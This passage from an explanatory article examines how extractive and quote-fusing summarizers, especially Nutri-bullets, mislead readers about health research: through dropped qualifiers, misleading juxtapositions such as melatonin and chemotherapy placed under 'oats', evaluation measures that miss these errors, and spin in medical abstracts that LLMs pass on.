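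| Other misleading content | The selection gives a false impression in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave their rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned a clean-up. One summarization program left out the rubbish, so the climbers' failure appeared to be the reason for the expedition. Another put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", as if they had died cleaning up rather than trying to reach the summit.

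At least one problem appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. At most 5% had incorrect references or incorrect connections, the only problems that make a summary state something the article does not support. The other problems make the summary unclear or give a skewed impression. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 30% and 42% of abstractive summaries from the same news collection were unfaithful, so copying is still considerably safer.

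The safest program copied the first three sentences of each article. The two worst chose the passages that best matched the reference summary, and the one that copied parts of sentences made the most incorrect connections. Nutri-bullets has both of these risks, because it copies parts of sentences and its training rewards similarity to the reference. It also combines passages from several abstracts, whereas the news programs summarized one article at a time.

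There is much less evidence from medicine. Zhang and colleagues checked 23 extractive summaries of PubMed papers and found three incorrect and six incomplete references or connections. Those summaries came from one of the two methods that did worst on news, so an ordinary program might do better. The template that turned a healing wound into a reason for an operation is an example of an incorrect connection from a patient's record.

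### Why automatic checks miss them

Copied sentences pass entailment checks easily. On the news summaries, the scores of two entailment models correlated at only 0.05 and 0.11 with the number of problems annotators found. The best existing measure, BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context, reached 0.37.

Zhang and colleagues built a checker called ExtEval for these problems. It groups the words that refer to the same person or thing in the article and in the summary, and looks for differences. It then looks for linking words whose neighbouring sentence is missing, and compares the emotional tone of the two texts. Its correlation with the annotators' count was 0.54, though the researchers designed it around the same five categories they used for labelling.

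ExtEval was best at detecting incomplete connections, with a correlation of 0.61. It was weak at detecting misleading selection (0.14), because a summary can omit an important fact without changing the tone. It also found fewer than half of the incorrect references.

### A barely intelligible summary with full marks

The Nutri-bullets summary of whole grains and cancer, written by constrained fusion, scored 4 out of 4 for faithfulness. But its last sentence begins "The whole grains are observed between intake of total fiber", goes on to mention colon cancer risk, and ends "per an incremental increase of 10 g day". It is hard to tell from this whether whole grains are good or bad for you.

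The wording closely matches the abstract of *Intake of dietary fiber, especially from cereal foods* (2010), a study of 108,081 Scandinavians. The original sentence begins "For men, an inverse association was observed", meaning that men who ate more fibre had less colon cancer, with a 26% lower rate for each extra 10 grams a day. The abstract reports a lower risk for women only with fibre from cereals, and no clear association with rectal cancer for either sex.

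The summary therefore lost the population and the direction of the effect. Nutri-bullets is trained to favour spans close to the verb phrase that contains the health condition, and here "an inverse association" came before the verb, which probably explains the loss. The joining model then seems to have filled the gap with the name of the food.

The sentence before it is the abstract's opening line, copied in full, which says that earlier findings on fibre and these cancers "have been inconsistent". The researchers gave this as a reason for doing their study, which found evidence of protection. Readers of the summary learn about the earlier uncertainty but not the new result. Healthline's own summary also calls the research mixed, so training the selector to match such summaries would make it more likely to pick this line.

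*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) has a separate category for fragments and other sentences that make no clear claim. Raters can't check such sentences against a source, so they may find no false claims, which could help explain the high faithfulness mark. But the raters also gave the summary 4 out of 4 for fluency, even though it opens with the fragment "Whole grains containing fiber." One example cannot discredit all the ratings, but it weakens the human evidence for constrained fusion.

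A finer scale might help with lost qualifiers. *CARE* (2026) uses three grades for medical summaries. The middle grade is for statements that have a basis in the source but change its scope or certainty. That grade would have fit the whole-grain summary if it had clearly reported less colon cancer but left out "for men".

### What oats have to do with chemotherapy

The summary about oats and breast cancer is easier to read and potentially more harmful. Two of its five sentences are about melatonin, a hormone that also occurs in some foods. According to one, melatonin strengthens the effect of docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, on breast cancer cells, and according to the other, it is a promising addition to chemotherapy.

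Both sentences come almost word for word from *Melatonin enhances the apoptotic effects and modulates the changes in gene expression* (Alonso-González, Menéndez-Menéndez and colleagues, 2018), the first from the title and the second from the abstract's opening line. The researchers treated cancer cells in a laboratory with docetaxel and melatonin. Their abstract does not mention oats or any other food.

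The summary never states that oats contain melatonin or that eating them helps chemotherapy. Each sentence is faithful to its source, but a reader who finds them together under the heading "oats" will naturally connect them and infer a claim that nobody tested. Someone having treatment for breast cancer might then decide to eat more oats. Shah and colleagues present the inclusion of melatonin as a success.

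The human-written reference summary also made the connection, stating that oats are a source of melatonin and that melatonin is associated with a lower risk of breast cancer. This may still overstate the benefit of oats, but it at least explains why melatonin is mentioned, and it does not bring in chemotherapy.

### Leaving out harms and null results

The oats summary is also one-sided. The human-written reference summary said that diets rich in soluble fibre and whole grains protected against breast cancer in some studies and showed no association in others. The generated summary kept only favourable statements about whole grains, and the only one that cites specific studies is about colorectal cancer.

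Constrained fusion's summary about bananas listed cancer, heart disease and ageing among the things antioxidants might help with. Like Healthline's summary, it left out the warning by Obrenovich and colleagues about possible harm. Training a selector to match Healthline's summary would not reward the selector for including that warning.

Constrained fusion did well on Shah and colleagues' measure of balance, scoring 94% on BreastCancer. But the measure counts neutral statements as balance, so a summary can pass without mentioning any harm or null result.

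### The trade between copying and readability

A program could avoid many of these problems by copying longer passages, but people want summaries because the originals are long and difficult. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested how much readers gain and lose as a system moves away from copying. They had 31 people judge answers to questions from four collections, one of which covered medical advice. The answers took five forms:

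| Form | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Snippets | Lists source passages of about 1,000 characters |
| Quoted | Joins short, exact quotations with a few other words |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations but keeps all the information |
| Entailed | Rewords and shortens, and may draw conclusions that follow from the quotations |
| Abstractive | May also add claims without a citation |

The quoted form is close to constrained fusion, with 82% of its words inside quotation marks. As the systems moved further from copying, readers found the answers more fluent and useful, but the answers also became harder to check. Just rewording the quotations increased the time needed to check a sentence by more than 40%, and some abstractive answers took three times as long to check as quoted ones. When GPT-4 answered without sources and another program added citations afterwards, the citations fully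 supported only 43.4% of the sentences.

For medical questions, shortening answers made them more useful, but paraphrasing them did not. For a question about how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer strung together nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger, while the entailed answer covered the subject in four sentences. Readers therefore benefited most when the system could leave things out, but such omissions can also remove a phrase like "for men" from a summary.

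The judges rated how useful an answer seemed, and many could not have known whether the medical advice was correct. They also checked citations because it was their job, but ordinary readers may not bother to.

### Three possible repairs

Keeping more of the surrounding text would have kept "For men, an inverse association" in the whole-grain summary. The good results from copying the first three sentences of a news article also support this approach, but that rule would fail on many abstracts. The first three sentences of the fibre study's abstract give the background, the purpose and the number of cancer cases, but no findings.

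Recski and colleagues tested a more flexible version on computing papers, giving LLMs either an ordinary extraction prompt or one that encouraged longer passages. With the model Mistral Small, the longer-passage prompt raised the share of relevant passages captured whole from 18% to 49%, but lowered the share of extracted words that were relevant from 40% to 34%. The researchers did not test whether readers misunderstood the longer extracts less often.

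No fixed amount of context would suit every case. For one search query, annotators marked only one sentence of a 4,700-character passage as relevant, but they marked three-quarters of another passage.

**Rewriting extracts so that they stand alone** is another option. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program that replaced a misleading "it" or "that" with the name used in the article. It corrected 16 of the 28 cases they tried. A current LLM would probably do better, but it could also insert the wrong name, and the extract would no longer be an exact quotation.

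**Linking each extract to its source** leaves the wording unchanged and lets readers check the context. In the test by Worledge and colleagues, people checked quoted sentences fastest. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* describes a system that builds hospital summaries from source sentences and links each sentence to its origin. Its summaries scored well for correctness in an informal evaluation, but were worse when notes were missing from the record. Neither study tested whether readers used the links to notice that a genuine quotation was misleading.

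### When the source is wrong

All three repairs depend on a sound source. An accurate extract from a biased or mistaken abstract repeats the problem and still counts as faithful. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a guide to rating summaries of patient notes, instructs raters not to mark a statement as fabricated or falsified if the LLM is repeating a doctor's error. This is a reasonable way to judge the LLM, but the repeated error could still harm the patient.

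Experts may object to a summary even if it copies its source exactly. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists stressed that summaries should not repeat wrong information from a source. They also objected to including drug doses studied in trials but not approved for patients.

Spin is common in medical abstracts. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a study that found it in about 60% of abstracts for trials without a significant main result. They tested 22 LLMs on 30 abstracts with spin from cancer trials of this kind, and on versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. Each LLM rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Human experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher after reading the versions with spin, and the difference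 was larger for every LLM.

The LLMs also passed the spin on when they wrote plain-language summaries. Three LLMs judged these summaries, and their average benefit ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. No humans rated the summaries, and the models are now old. Yun and colleagues found that LLMs can often recognise spin when asked, and that suitable prompts can reduce its effect.

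A program that only copies text has fewer ways to correct spin. One of the abstracts concluded that a breast cancer treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator. It reported a hazard ratio of 0.92, meaning the disease progressed at 0.92 times the rate with the comparator. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the treatment could have been somewhat better or worse. A program could copy those figures instead of the conclusion, but Nutri-bullets' training favours spans without numerical details.

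The rewritten version also reported death rates of 35.4% with the treatment and 33.5% with the comparator. The original abstract had left these out, so no program could have extracted them from it.
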